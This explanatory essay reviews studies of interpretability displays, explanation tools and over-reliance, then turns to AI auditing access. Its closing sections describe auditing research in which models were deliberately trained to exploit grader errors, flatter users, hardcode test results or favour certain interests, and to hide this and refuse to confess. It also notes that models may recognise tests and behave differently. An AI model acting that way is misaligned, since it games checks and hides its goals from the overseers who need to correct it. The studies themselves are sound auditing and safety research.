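People who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their desire to see it again at 6.05. But they wrote about as many different prompts as the control group (1.64 against 1.58 on average), ended up with similar chatbots, and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Pataranutaporn told MIT's *3 Questions* that the result shows "transparency alone is not enough".

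After the chat, people who had seen the chart trusted their chatbot more, with an average of 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 (p = 0.042). The paper concludes that the display increased trust, but the evidence for this is weak because this group also began with slightly higher trust, and the change from before to after did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.437).

The meaning of any increase would also depend on how well the gauges measure each trait. To check this, the team had Claude write system prompts that asked for each trait at levels from 1 to 5. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in the scores that a straight-line relationship with the requested level explains. It was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity, but about 0.56 for sycophancy and only 0.34 for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Shorter prompts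 also tended to get more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning.

The chart drew every wedge the same way, even when the fit was poor. The question about trust included a reminder that models can be sycophantic or honest, so it concerned one of the less reliable gauges. In MIT News' *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn compares the display to "a brain scan for AI", which suggests more precision than the display has. A designer could blur the edges of the less reliable wedges or leave those traits out.

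One participant did use the chart to catch a problem. They had asked for truth and honesty, saw that the chart gave these little weight, and then received false information from the chatbot. This is how the tool should work, but with such a weak gauge, a single case could be luck.

### The second study: a display that keeps up

A chatbot's behaviour can change during a long conversation, and a chart of the system prompt cannot show this. For their second study, the team used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and reduced the traits to six: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. They added a panel that plots one trait's score for every turn of the conversation. After each message, the interface selects the trait that has changed most and marks it in the chart, the panel and the chat.

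The 246 participants each had two ten-minute conversations, one with a standard assistant and one with a bold character willing to play any role. Nobody had a display in the first session. In the second, 81 people again had none, 85 had a static chart based on the system prompt, and 80 had the updating display. Before and after each chat, they rated the chatbot on the six traits from −10 to 10. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and calculated each person's error:

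error = √( Σ (rating − score)² ÷ 6 ).

The main measure compared people's ratings with the average score over the whole conversation. People with either display had a smaller error than people without one (d = −0.36, p = 0.008), where d is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. If errors follow a bell curve, a random person with a display would have a smaller error than a random person without one about 60 per cent of the time. People with the updating display had a smaller error than people with the static one (d = −0.32, p = 0.037), but not when the team compared ratings with the scores at the start or end of the conversation. The team had not registered its hypotheses in advance, so the second result in particular needs repeating.

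The control group became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, by 0.41 points out of 7 (p = 0.046), and trusted it more. The groups with displays showed no such increase. Karny and colleagues suggest that the displays prevented overconfidence, but they tested the change in each group separately and did not report whether the changes differed between groups. The trust result is also the opposite of their conclusion from the first study.

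### Scoring people against the display

The "error" in this study is the distance between a person's rating and the trait score, which is the number on the display. People who could see the score gave ratings closer to it than people who could not, but this would happen even if the gauges were wrong.

Suppose a chatbot's replies are fairly empathetic and independent readers would rate them 0.6, but a faulty gauge shows −0.4. A participant who sees only the replies also rates them 0.6. Another participant, who sees the gauge as well, rates them 0.1, halfway between the readers' rating and the gauge reading.

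| Participant | Rating | Error by the gauge | Error by the readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the replies | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Sees the replies and the gauge | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The faulty gauge has made the second participant's judgement worse, even though it has halved their error by the study's measure. The result is therefore good news only if the scores accurately measure how the chatbot behaved.

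One participant, P224, asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and on getting work as an audiobook narrator. They glanced at the display but decided to judge the replies by reading them. They found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and rated its empathy at 1, the highest possible rating. The empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38, so Karny and colleagues counted the rating as wrong by 1.38 points and placed P224 among the least accurate participants, though they acknowledge that the replies read as supportive. P229, who watched the percentages closely, was among the most accurate, rating the chatbot's empathy at −0.4 when its average score was −0.46.

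The researchers defend the scores by arguing that activations can contain information that doesn't show in the text. For example, a model might be going along with a user's prejudice even though its reply does not look sycophantic. That is possible, but the argument is difficult to make about empathy, because the empathy direction came from replies that a GPT model had selected by reading their text. A person who reads the text is therefore using the same kind of evidence that defined the trait.

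The validation does not settle the matter either. For the second study, the team had Claude write prompts at ten levels of each trait, and the scores fitted these levels closely (R² of at least 0.90 for all six traits). Three people, one of them an author, checked 60 of the prompts and on average came within one point of the intended level, but they rated the prompts, not the replies. This shows that the gauge can measure how empathetic the instructions tell the chatbot to be, but not that it can detect changes nobody asked for, which are the reason for having an updating display. R² also stays the same if every score shifts by the same amount, so it can't reveal a misplaced zero, which could make a supportive chatbot look unempathetic on every turn.

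The researchers also simulated conversations with messages designed to bring out each trait. Messages meant to elicit empathy raised the assistant's empathy score by an average of 0.66, while those meant to elicit sycophancy raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the assistant resisted the flattery or the gauge hardly responded to it, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Another participant, P234, rated the assistant as mildly sycophantic when the gauge indicated honesty on most turns, and the researchers counted this as an error too. Karny and colleagues suggest that people could use the display to watch for sycophancy in sensitive work, but they might miss it with a gauge that moves so little.

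The first session, in which nobody had a display, gives another reason for doubt. Over ten minutes of chatting, the average gap between people's ratings and the scores grew from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing character. Karny and colleagues conclude that reading a chatbot's replies does not help people understand its underlying behaviour. But if the scores measured behaviour that people could observe, chatting should have narrowed the gap, so the fault may lie with the gauge as much as with the people.

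One case supports the gauge. P146 had the static chart, which showed the assistant as very slightly empathetic. After changing the subject to personal finance, they found the assistant "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7. The live score, which they could not see, had dropped to a similar average of −0.51. However, the researchers had picked this participant for a relatively low error, so the case is weak evidence of how often such agreement occurs.

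### The reply, and a better test

Karny and colleagues anticipated the objection that participants were simply reading the answer off the display. They reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation, which meant combining many readings. This shows that participants looked at the display, remembered it and summarised it sensibly, which is a real achievement for non-specialists using a new kind of chart. It also answers one question that applies to any display, namely whether people can read it.

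Averaging the readings does not make the reference independent. The average of 12 faulty readings is still faulty, and the panel plots each trait's score for every turn, so people can estimate the average by eye. The task made this more likely by asking participants to rate the "activation level" of each trait instead of how the chatbot had behaved. The comparison between the two displays has the same problem, because the updating display contained the readings that went into the reference average, while the static one contained only the first. The largest effect (d = −0.49) was on the ratings before the chat, when people with a display had the chart in front of them and the reference was the score it showed. The researchers treat that result mainly as a check that people understood the chart.

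A better test would use reference ratings that are independent of the display. Most simply, the team could ask several readers who have not seen any scores to rate the replies in the saved conversations, then measure every participant's error against those ratings. If people with the display still did better, the display would have helped them judge the chatbot. The team already has the conversations and participants' ratings, so it would need no new chats.

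Some traits can be measured more objectively. For sycophancy, researchers could ask the chatbot factual questions, insist on a wrong answer, and count how often it gives in. Participants would predict this count after their own conversation, with or without the display. The experiment would also test the claim that activations reveal what the text does not show. A high sycophancy score after a harmless-looking reply would support that claim if it predicted that the chatbot would soon give in.

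A third group could see a sham display, with scores from somebody else's conversation. If their ratings moved towards the sham scores as readily as other people's moved towards the real ones, people would be following the gauge without checking it against the replies. A fourth group could see gauges from a language model that only read the text. Karny and colleagues rejected this cheaper method because it has no access to the model's activations, but they did not compare the two. If the text-based gauges worked as well, the display would not need a chatbot's activations and could work with commercial models too.

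These questions matter more as the gauges become public. Anthropic's *assistant axis* describes a demonstration on Neuronpedia with a live reading of how far a chatbot has drifted from its usual helpful character. On 15 October 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced the Drift Calibrator, a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab that it classes as interface research. If the Drift Calibrator gives visitors feedback based on the trait scores, they will learn to agree with the gauge. They could also learn when to doubt it if the feedback comes from independent ratings of the replies.

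## What exploring does to trust and judgement

People who tried MIT's trait gauges wanted to see them again, but ended up with much the same chatbots as people without them. Researchers have had mixed results like this with explanation tools for years. A person can like a tool, feel that they understand the model, really understand it, or make better decisions with its help, and a gain in one of these often comes without a gain in the next.

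### Four outcomes and how to measure them

| Outcome | Usual measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the tool | Ratings, or a choice between two tools | Was the chat easier to use than the dashboard? |
| Feeling that one understands | A self-rating | "I understand the admission algorithm", from 1 to 7 |
| Understanding | Questions with right answers, often about new cases | Which of these three applicants has the best chance? |
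| Deciding better | The person's own decisions, compared with those of people without the tool | How close was the estimate to the price the flat sold for? |

Many studies also ask about trust, usually in a questionnaire. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is how far people follow the model when they decide. When the decision is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's estimate − first estimate|.

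Suppose someone values a flat at $900,000, sees the model's estimate of $1.3 million and settles on $1.1 million. They have moved $200,000 of a possible $400,000, so the weight they gave the model's estimate is 0.5. They were right to move halfway if the flat sells for $1.1 million, but should have ignored the model if it sells for $900,000. More trust or reliance is therefore not an improvement in itself.

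### What lay readers learned by changing the inputs

Some of the best evidence for interaction comes from Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*. They built a model that sorts applicants for a master's course into four groups, from strong accept to strong reject, and asked 199 people online to work out how it decided. Seven in ten participants said they knew little or nothing about algorithms.

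The interfaces differed in two ways. Interactive versions let people change an applicant's grades or test scores and see the resulting decision, while static versions showed fixed profiles. White-box versions, unlike black-box ones, had a bar chart of how much each attribute contributed to the decision. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

Everyone then answered 12 questions. The researchers hid the names of some attributes and asked what would happen if these increased, so that participants couldn't rely on obvious guesses, such as that better grades help. The control group got 4.6 questions right on average. The static versions scored 5.2 (black-box) and 6.0 (white-box), and the interactive versions scored 6.9 (black-box) and 7.5 (white-box). Interaction raised the score by about two questions, and the bar chart raised it by about one.

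People's ratings of their own understanding did not always match their scores. Interaction raised these ratings by half a point out of seven. The bar chart improved scores but did not significantly raise the ratings. People with more technical experience felt they understood more but did not score higher, and those with a degree answered about one more question correctly without rating their understanding higher. Trust was much the same in every group. Some participants didn't want a machine to decide on admissions, however well they understood it.

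The interactive groups took nearly five minutes longer than the static ones, which may explain part of their advantage. Cheng and colleagues also seem to have left the interface open during the quiz, so some people could have looked up answers by entering an applicant's details. Looking up answers this way is a useful skill, since an auditor would have the tool too, but it isn't the same as knowing how the model works. The model was also a simple weighted sum of 15 attributes, which is much easier to learn by trial and error than a language model.

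### Visible weights and an overpriced flat

Understanding a model doesn't necessarily help people notice when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Everyone saw the same flats and essentially the same predictions. The only differences were whether the model used two features or eight and whether its weights were visible.

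In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary flats they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its weights hidden, even though most people would have done better by accepting the model's prices unchanged.

The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000. That weight shows why the estimate was far too high, yet people who could see the model's weights corrected the estimate less than people who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

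Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat. For another unusual flat, whose sale price was known, people with any version of the model made worse estimates than people with no model.

### Data scientists and planted errors

A 2020 study found similar mistakes among trained professionals. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company. They gave each one a model that predicts whether a person has a high income, along with one of two popular explanation tools. One tool displays a model whose parts are simple enough to draw as separate curves. The other, SHAP, estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction.

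The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For one of them, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, as careless analysts do with missing values. This made predicted income jump at 38. Only four of the 11 data scientists questioned the jump. Another wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the data scientists noticed two or three of the six problems, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

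Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Depending on the chart, between 2 and 6 per cent accurately described what its score axis meant. Yet about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not for deployment. Some trusted the tools because they were public and popular, and one of the 11 participants in the first study reasoned that such a tool "must be doing something right".

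The charts did contain the evidence. One survey participant with only two months' experience saw the jump in the late thirties and worried that the model had learned something about one group of people. Participants with more experience also tended to give lower deployment ratings. But most people used the charts to justify the model instead of looking for faults in it.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

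In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people think they know how everyday devices work until they have to explain them. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations of AI produce the same illusion.

Participants explored a model that predicts whether borrowers will fail to repay a loan. A spreadsheet showed 16 loan requests, with red shading on details that raised the predicted risk and blue on those that lowered it. They could load 16 new requests or invent one. They then wrote an explanation of the model, predicted its output for new requests and saw how many they got right. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. Forty people did this with a moderator present and 107 did it online.

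| Stage | Average self-rating, moderated | Average self-rating, online |
|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the shaded spreadsheet | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the moderated group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. The online participants were less sure of their understanding at the end than before they saw any explanation. Many studies stop after the second row, and the results up to that point would have suggested that the explanations worked.

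No group took the test without the explanations, so the results don't show how much people learned from exploring. The test was also hard, since six questions required choosing the correct risk band from five. But people rated their understanding above the middle of the scale while getting about a third of the answers right. As in the PatchLens study, their self-ratings were a poor guide to what they still had to learn.

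### Explanation by conversation

Many people don't know which chart to open or how to read it, so several groups have tried letting them ask questions in ordinary language. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system for models that work on tables of data. A language model translates the user's question into a command, such as selecting patients over 30 and raising their body mass index by 10. Ordinary software runs the command and puts the result into a sentence. In this example, the share of patients for whom the model predicts diabetes rises from 53.2 to 69.9 per cent.

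The software computes the numbers, so the language model can't invent them, but it can translate the question into the wrong command. In tests on three datasets, the best translator produced exactly the right command for 64 to 77 per cent of questions. It did much worse on questions that combined operations in ways that were not in its training data. Some mismatches may have been harmless, but others would give the user a correct answer to a different question. TalkToModel repeats the conditions it has applied, such as "age greater than 30", which helps careful readers notice these errors.

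Healthcare workers and graduate students in machine learning compared TalkToModel, a conversational interface, with a popular dashboard. More than 80 per cent of each group found TalkToModel easier to use, and most were more confident in the answers they reached with it. Slack and colleagues also report that people were more effective with it. The study shows that people could use the tool to find facts, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain patient, but the tasks did not require them to decide whether to believe the model.

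*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested that decision with 306 people. Each participant judged ten loan applicants, first alone and then after seeing advice from a model that was right 70 per cent of the time. A control group saw only the advice. The others could also explore five kinds of explanation, using either a dashboard or one of three chatbots. The first chatbot used menus and fixed replies. The second did the same but directed people back to the details they had based their first decision on. The third used GPT-4 to answer freely typed questions and choose which explanations to run.

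He and colleagues measured reliance in cases where the person and the model disagreed. The person should switch to the model's answer if only the model was right, and keep their own if only they were right.

| Group | Switched when the model was right | Kept their own right answer | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
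| Chatbot with menus | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Chatbot with reminders | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

Explanations made people follow the model more, whether it was right or wrong. The benefits and harm roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Every group did worse than the model alone. People who talked to GPT-4 spent almost three times as long as the control group and gave up nearly 90% of their correct answers when the model contradicted them. They were significantly worse at keeping those answers than dashboard users, but users of the other two chatbots were not.

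According to the paper's abstract, conversation led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but neither difference was statistically significant. The paper also reports that the GPT-4 group was worse than the other groups with explanations at understanding how the model used the applicants' details. To measure this, the researchers asked participants to name the three details that had most influenced their own decision, and compared these with the model's ranking. This measure is doubtful because someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would have scored badly.

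He and colleagues blame the illusion of explanatory depth, in which fluent answers make people feel that they understand the model and that it must be competent. This is plausible, because people who reported more understanding also tended to over-rely more. But an hour of conversation is tiring, and some participants may have accepted the advice to finish sooner. Only three of the ten recommendations were wrong, so each person also had few chances to resist a wrong one. The study therefore needs repeating, preferably with a time limit. Today's language models would probably choose explanations more accurately than GPT-4, but they also write more persuasively.

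These experiments all used models with a few named inputs. There is less evidence about displays of a language model's activations, and the two trait-gauge studies reported opposite effects on trust. A feature page is harder to read than a list of loan details, so there is little reason to expect people to be more careful with it.

### How exploring misleads, and what it can find

Six of Chromik and colleagues' moderated participants thought aloud as they explored. One soon decided that a borrower's credit history affected the risk in the same way regardless of the other details. Another reduced several observations to the rule that self-employed people in rural areas are a high risk, and missed that gender mattered too. Both had found a pattern that fitted what was on the screen, so they had little reason to keep looking, and nothing in the spreadsheet prompted them to.

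Trying many views also makes false discoveries more likely. Suppose a display of pure noise has a 5 per cent chance of showing something striking. Someone who looks at 20 independent displays has a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one that does (1 − 0.95²⁰). If they remember that one and forget the other 19, they will think they have made a discovery. None of these experiments measured how often this happens, but interactive tools make it easy to try many views. A visitor to Neuronpedia can open 20 features in a few minutes, and someone moving the sliders on a t-SNE map can produce 20 pictures of the same data.

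People can also generalise too far from one prompt. Suppose a ranking model marks down older applicants in one occupation out of ten. Someone who changes the age on one randomly chosen application has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no effect, and may conclude that the model is fair. Testing ten random applications gives a 65 per cent chance of including an affected one, and testing 29 raises it to 95 per cent. Visitors rarely choose examples at random, and most will try an occupation they know. Several participants in Chromik and colleagues' study said they found it hard to judge when an unusual case justified a general conclusion.

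But exploring can also correct these mistakes. The participant with the theory about credit history kept loading new loan requests until one contradicted it. Another noticed a cell with unusually strong shading, realised that the details must affect each other, and changed them one at a time to find out how. If the page had been a printed figure with 16 fixed requests, the first participant might have kept the wrong theory, because those 16 might not have included the exception.

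One exception refutes a claim that something always happens, however many examples support it, so a good interface would make exceptions easy to find. For example, once a user had stated a rule, the interface could search the data for the cases that fit the rule worst and show those first. Two of Chromik and colleagues' participants similarly wanted better sorting that would group requests with similar effects.

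### Asking for a prediction first

Asking people for their own judgement before the interface shows them anything can make them more critical. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, 999 people priced all 12 flats before they knew a model would be involved. They then saw its predictions and could revise their prices. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the overpriced flats than people who did not.

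This is encouraging, but the researchers designed the experiment to measure the weight of advice. Participants received much less training than in the earlier experiments, and no group saw the model first, so the difference may have another cause. In the study by He and colleagues, participants also decided before seeing the advice, and those given explanations still abandoned most of the correct answers that the model contradicted.

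People's first guesses may not stay independent of the model for long, either. In a pilot, people priced each flat just before seeing the model's estimate for it. Those with the visible two-feature model began guessing closer to its estimates, presumably because they had learned its weights from earlier flats. This made their guesses a weaker check on the model.

Chromik and colleagues' results suggest that when people are asked to predict what the model will do, seeing their mistakes matters more than making the predictions. Online participants' self-ratings barely changed after they made predictions, but dropped when they saw how many were wrong. Writing an explanation lowered the moderated group's ratings but did not significantly lower those of the online group, who spent less time on it. An interface on a public website should therefore show the right answer after each prediction instead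 of relying on visitors to notice what they don't know. Chromik and colleagues did not test whether people then make better decisions.

### Comparing with a scrambled version

Randomisation tests of heat maps check whether a map changes when random values replace the model's weights. An interface could offer readers a similar test by showing a display of the real model beside one of a scrambled model. If readers find both equally convincing, they will know that the display looks plausible whatever the model has learned.

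The closest evidence comes from a survey by Kaur and colleagues. About half the participants saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate the explanations as less reasonable, or the model as less ready for deployment, than the other participants did. One used a rearranged chart to explain why a married, college-educated person should have a high income, and found that it made "actual sense".

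People can miss nonsense when they see it alone. The survey doesn't show whether they would recognise it beside the real chart, because each participant saw only one version. The researchers also scrambled the labels and left the model intact. The side-by-side comparison is easy to build and worth testing, but designers can't yet assume it works.

### Putting the limits next to the result

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' fourth experiment had 800 participants. Half of them saw a warning in red that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take this into account. Among people who saw no warning, visible weights again made them worse at correcting the model. The warning led people to correct the model more, and visible weights then made no significant difference.

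This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, because the researchers assigned the warning at random and registered their hypotheses in advance. But they knew which flats the model would get wrong and placed the warnings there. A real tool would need software to detect unusual cases, and that software would sometimes flag cases the model handles well. The experiment does not show whether people keep paying attention after several false alarms, or whether they start changing good predictions.

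Less evidence supports general caveats. Kaur and colleagues gave their participants a tutorial explaining the scores, but very few could describe the scores afterwards. A warning probably works better if it is about the case on the screen. On a feature page, for example, it could appear when a visitor's sentence activates the feature much less strongly than any of the examples used to label it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them. In a study by He and colleagues, a dashboard showed each explanation only when people opened it, but they still relied too much on the advice, so hiding the details is unlikely to be enough to prevent over-reliance.

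### Checking a written claim against the data

The newest remedy is a prototype described in *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues, 2025). Users look at a chart of a model's behaviour and type what they think it shows. A language model turns the sentence into a precise claim and prompts the user to fill in anything missing. The software then highlights the relevant part of the chart and, if another kind of chart would suit the claim better, draws that too.

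In one example, a user looks at a scatterplot and writes that blood pressure contributes to increased diabetes progression in most patients. The tool restates this as a claim that more patients have a positive contribution from blood pressure than a negative one. It then draws the two groups side by side, showing that the negative group is larger. The scatterplot contained the same data but made the groups hard to count.

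Twenty-five people tried the prototype online, and 84 per cent called the additions very helpful, which measures how much they liked them. A more useful result is that when participants had failed to recognise a statement as false from the original chart, they spotted the error 56 per cent of the time after seeing the additions. But the paper describes no comparison group, and a second look at the original chart might have exposed some of the errors too. It also doesn't report how often the additions made people reject a true statement. Three people the researchers interviewed said the tool made them think more carefully, but that using it well required some knowledge of charts and explanation methods.

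Nuthalapati and colleagues' prototype tests a claim against explanation data (SHAP values), not against the model, so a false claim can pass if those values misrepresent the model. To extend this approach, the software could also turn a claim such as "this feature makes the model mention plants" into an intervention, run it on a few hundred prompts that the user did not choose, and show the failures first.

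## What an auditor needs from an interface

An auditor has to convince other people, including a developer who may dispute the finding, while someone exploring a model to learn about it can stop once they are satisfied. The auditor therefore needs a claim precise enough to be proved wrong, enough access to the model to test it, and a search that could have found evidence against it. They also need a record that lets someone else repeat the work, and an estimate of how often the method raises false alarms or misses real problems. Most of the displays described so far help people come up with claims but do little to help them show that those claims are true.

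### From a bar on the screen to a finding

Three people who used TalkTuner, a Harvard dashboard that shows what a chatbot infers about its user, got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. An auditor who noticed this might suspect that the chatbot infers users' gender and answers men and women differently. This suspicion involves three claims: the answers differ, the activations contain information about the user's gender, and this information causes the difference. It makes sense to test the answers first, because the activations matter much less if the answers are the same.

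The auditor first writes down an exact claim, such as "this version of the model suggests more activities in a travel itinerary when the request reveals that the user is a man." The auditor then collects 400 travel requests, writes a male and a female version of each, and counts how often the male version gets more activities. Assuming for simplicity that there are no ties, the count should be about 200 if gender makes no difference, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. Chance alone would give a count between 180 and 220 about 95 per cent of the time, so a count of 240 would be strong evidence of a difference, while 207 would not.

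The auditor has to choose the measure in advance, because the largest of several gaps may be due to chance. The auditor also needs a control for the requests. If two versions of a request differ in the user's first name, the model may be responding to the age or social class that the name suggests. Comparing pairs of male names would show how much the answers vary for such reasons.

To check the claim about activations, the auditor can train a probe on some of the conversations and test it on the rest. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar case, in which a model might pander to users who reveal that they are conservative or liberal. Harmless answers to a set of test questions would be limited evidence that the model doesn't pander. The paper argues that the evidence would be stronger if a classifier could not use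 the model's internal representations to distinguish the two kinds of user. This holds only if the classifier would have found the information had it been there. In the image models that count objects, some activations affected the count although probes could barely read the count from them. The auditor should therefore check that the same kind of probe can detect something the model is known to use, such as the user's destination.

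To test the claim about causes, the auditor needs to intervene on the model, for example by removing the part of each activation that lies along the gender direction and running all 800 requests again. If the male version's wins fall from 240 to 206, while an equally large change in a random direction leaves them at 238, the gender direction probably accounts for most of the difference. If the count stays at 240, the direction the probe found doesn't explain the difference, but the finding that men get more activities still holds.

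A second auditor would need the model's version, the 800 requests, the settings that control randomness, the probe's weights and the code. They would also need a list of the comparisons the first auditor tried and dropped. An interface could save all of this automatically, whereas a link to the final screen doesn't show how many screens came before it. The second auditor should write new requests as well as rerun the old ones, since a flaw in the old requests would produce the same wrong result every time.

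### What each level of access allows

Casper and colleagues classify audits by what the auditor can see. Here is what each level would add to the audit of the travel chatbot:

| Access | What it includes | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs only | Whether men and women get different itineraries |
| Grey-box | Some internal numbers, such as token probabilities or selected activations | Whether a probe can read the user's gender |
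| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to retrain the model | Whether the gender direction causes the difference |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the developer's own tests | Where the difference may have come from |

One argument against relying on outputs is that nobody can try every possible input, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. Outputs also don't let the auditor examine the parts of a product separately. For example, a filter that blocks offensive answers might hide a bias that would reappear if the company changed the filter. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve this, because a language model's explanation of its decision often doesn't match how it reached that decision.

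White-box access makes searches more efficient. Gradients can guide the auditor towards inputs that make the model fail, including strings of characters that no person would think of typing. Retraining the model on a few examples can reveal abilities that the developer had suppressed but not removed. Background information also helps an auditor decide where to look first, for example if they learn that the people who rated the model's answers during training were nearly all young men.

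*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to outputs. It treats access to them as the necessary minimum, and points out that the same test works for any type of model and that this access carries less risk than deeper access. Its claim that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice" holds only if the public gets the version the auditor tested and the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

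The two papers conflict less than their emphasis suggests. A model's outputs are the best evidence that it treats men and women differently, and a heat map or feature page cannot replace them. But outputs are much weaker evidence that the model never does so, and an auditor can learn little from them about the cause.

Developers object that deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model itself, which criminals could then misuse. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but they take the risk of leaks seriously and propose protections. Auditors could practise on a mock version of the model, then send their calculations to the developer's servers and receive only the results. They could also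 work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites. Contracts and laws could require confidentiality and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

Remote access is the most relevant to interface design. PatchLens already lets beginners change activations in a model that runs on somebody else's computers, although that model is open, so nothing about it needs to be kept secret. Casper and colleagues warn that with a secret model, an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some internal numbers, such as products of weights and activations. They suggest letting the developer object to a particular request and having somebody else decide. Otherwise, the audited company would decide which questions the auditor may ask.

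### Finding a fault that somebody planted

A fair way to test an auditing tool is to hide a fault in a model and see whether auditors find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, training a model to exploit errors in the automatic grading used during training and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model text and read the replies, did not.

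This supports Casper and colleagues' argument, but four teams are a small sample, and the participants were specialists. The successful teams also used sparse autoencoders, tests of behaviour and searches of the training data, so their success can't be credited to the interpretability tools alone.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*, with an AI agent as the auditor. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flattered users, another favoured Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and another gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods, one more effective than the other, to train the models not to confess. Every combination of behaviour and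 training methods was included, for a total of 56 models.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and in most conditions had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each tool.

| Tool added to the chat | Uses activations? | Success rate |
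|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many simulated messages from users | No | 53.2% |
| Many answers with the opening words already written | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a second language model prepared a varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts for the same techniques itself, it did no better than with chat alone. In two thirds of the attempts where text continuation was available, the agent never used it.

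Tools that use activations helped with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. For this group, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With the stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse. Sparse autoencoders, the source of most public feature pages, gave little benefit overall, but they did help with one model that was sceptical of laws regulating AI. Features about AI governance led the agent to ask about such laws, and it found the behaviour in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. With the varied texts, however, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16.

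Tools that reveal relevant evidence often fail to help auditors and can even leave them worse off. Sheshadri and colleagues looked into why. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder found features for the format of programming contests, which was a strong clue, but the agent auditing the model went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

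The auditor in these results was a small model from 2025, and both people and newer agents might use the same features better. Anthropic's test of written explanations of activations was more encouraging, but its auditor was also an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the planted behaviours may also be easier to find than faults that arise on their own. The best tools don't need activations, but most public chat pages don't let users write the opening words of the model's answer, so an outsider would still need the developer's help.

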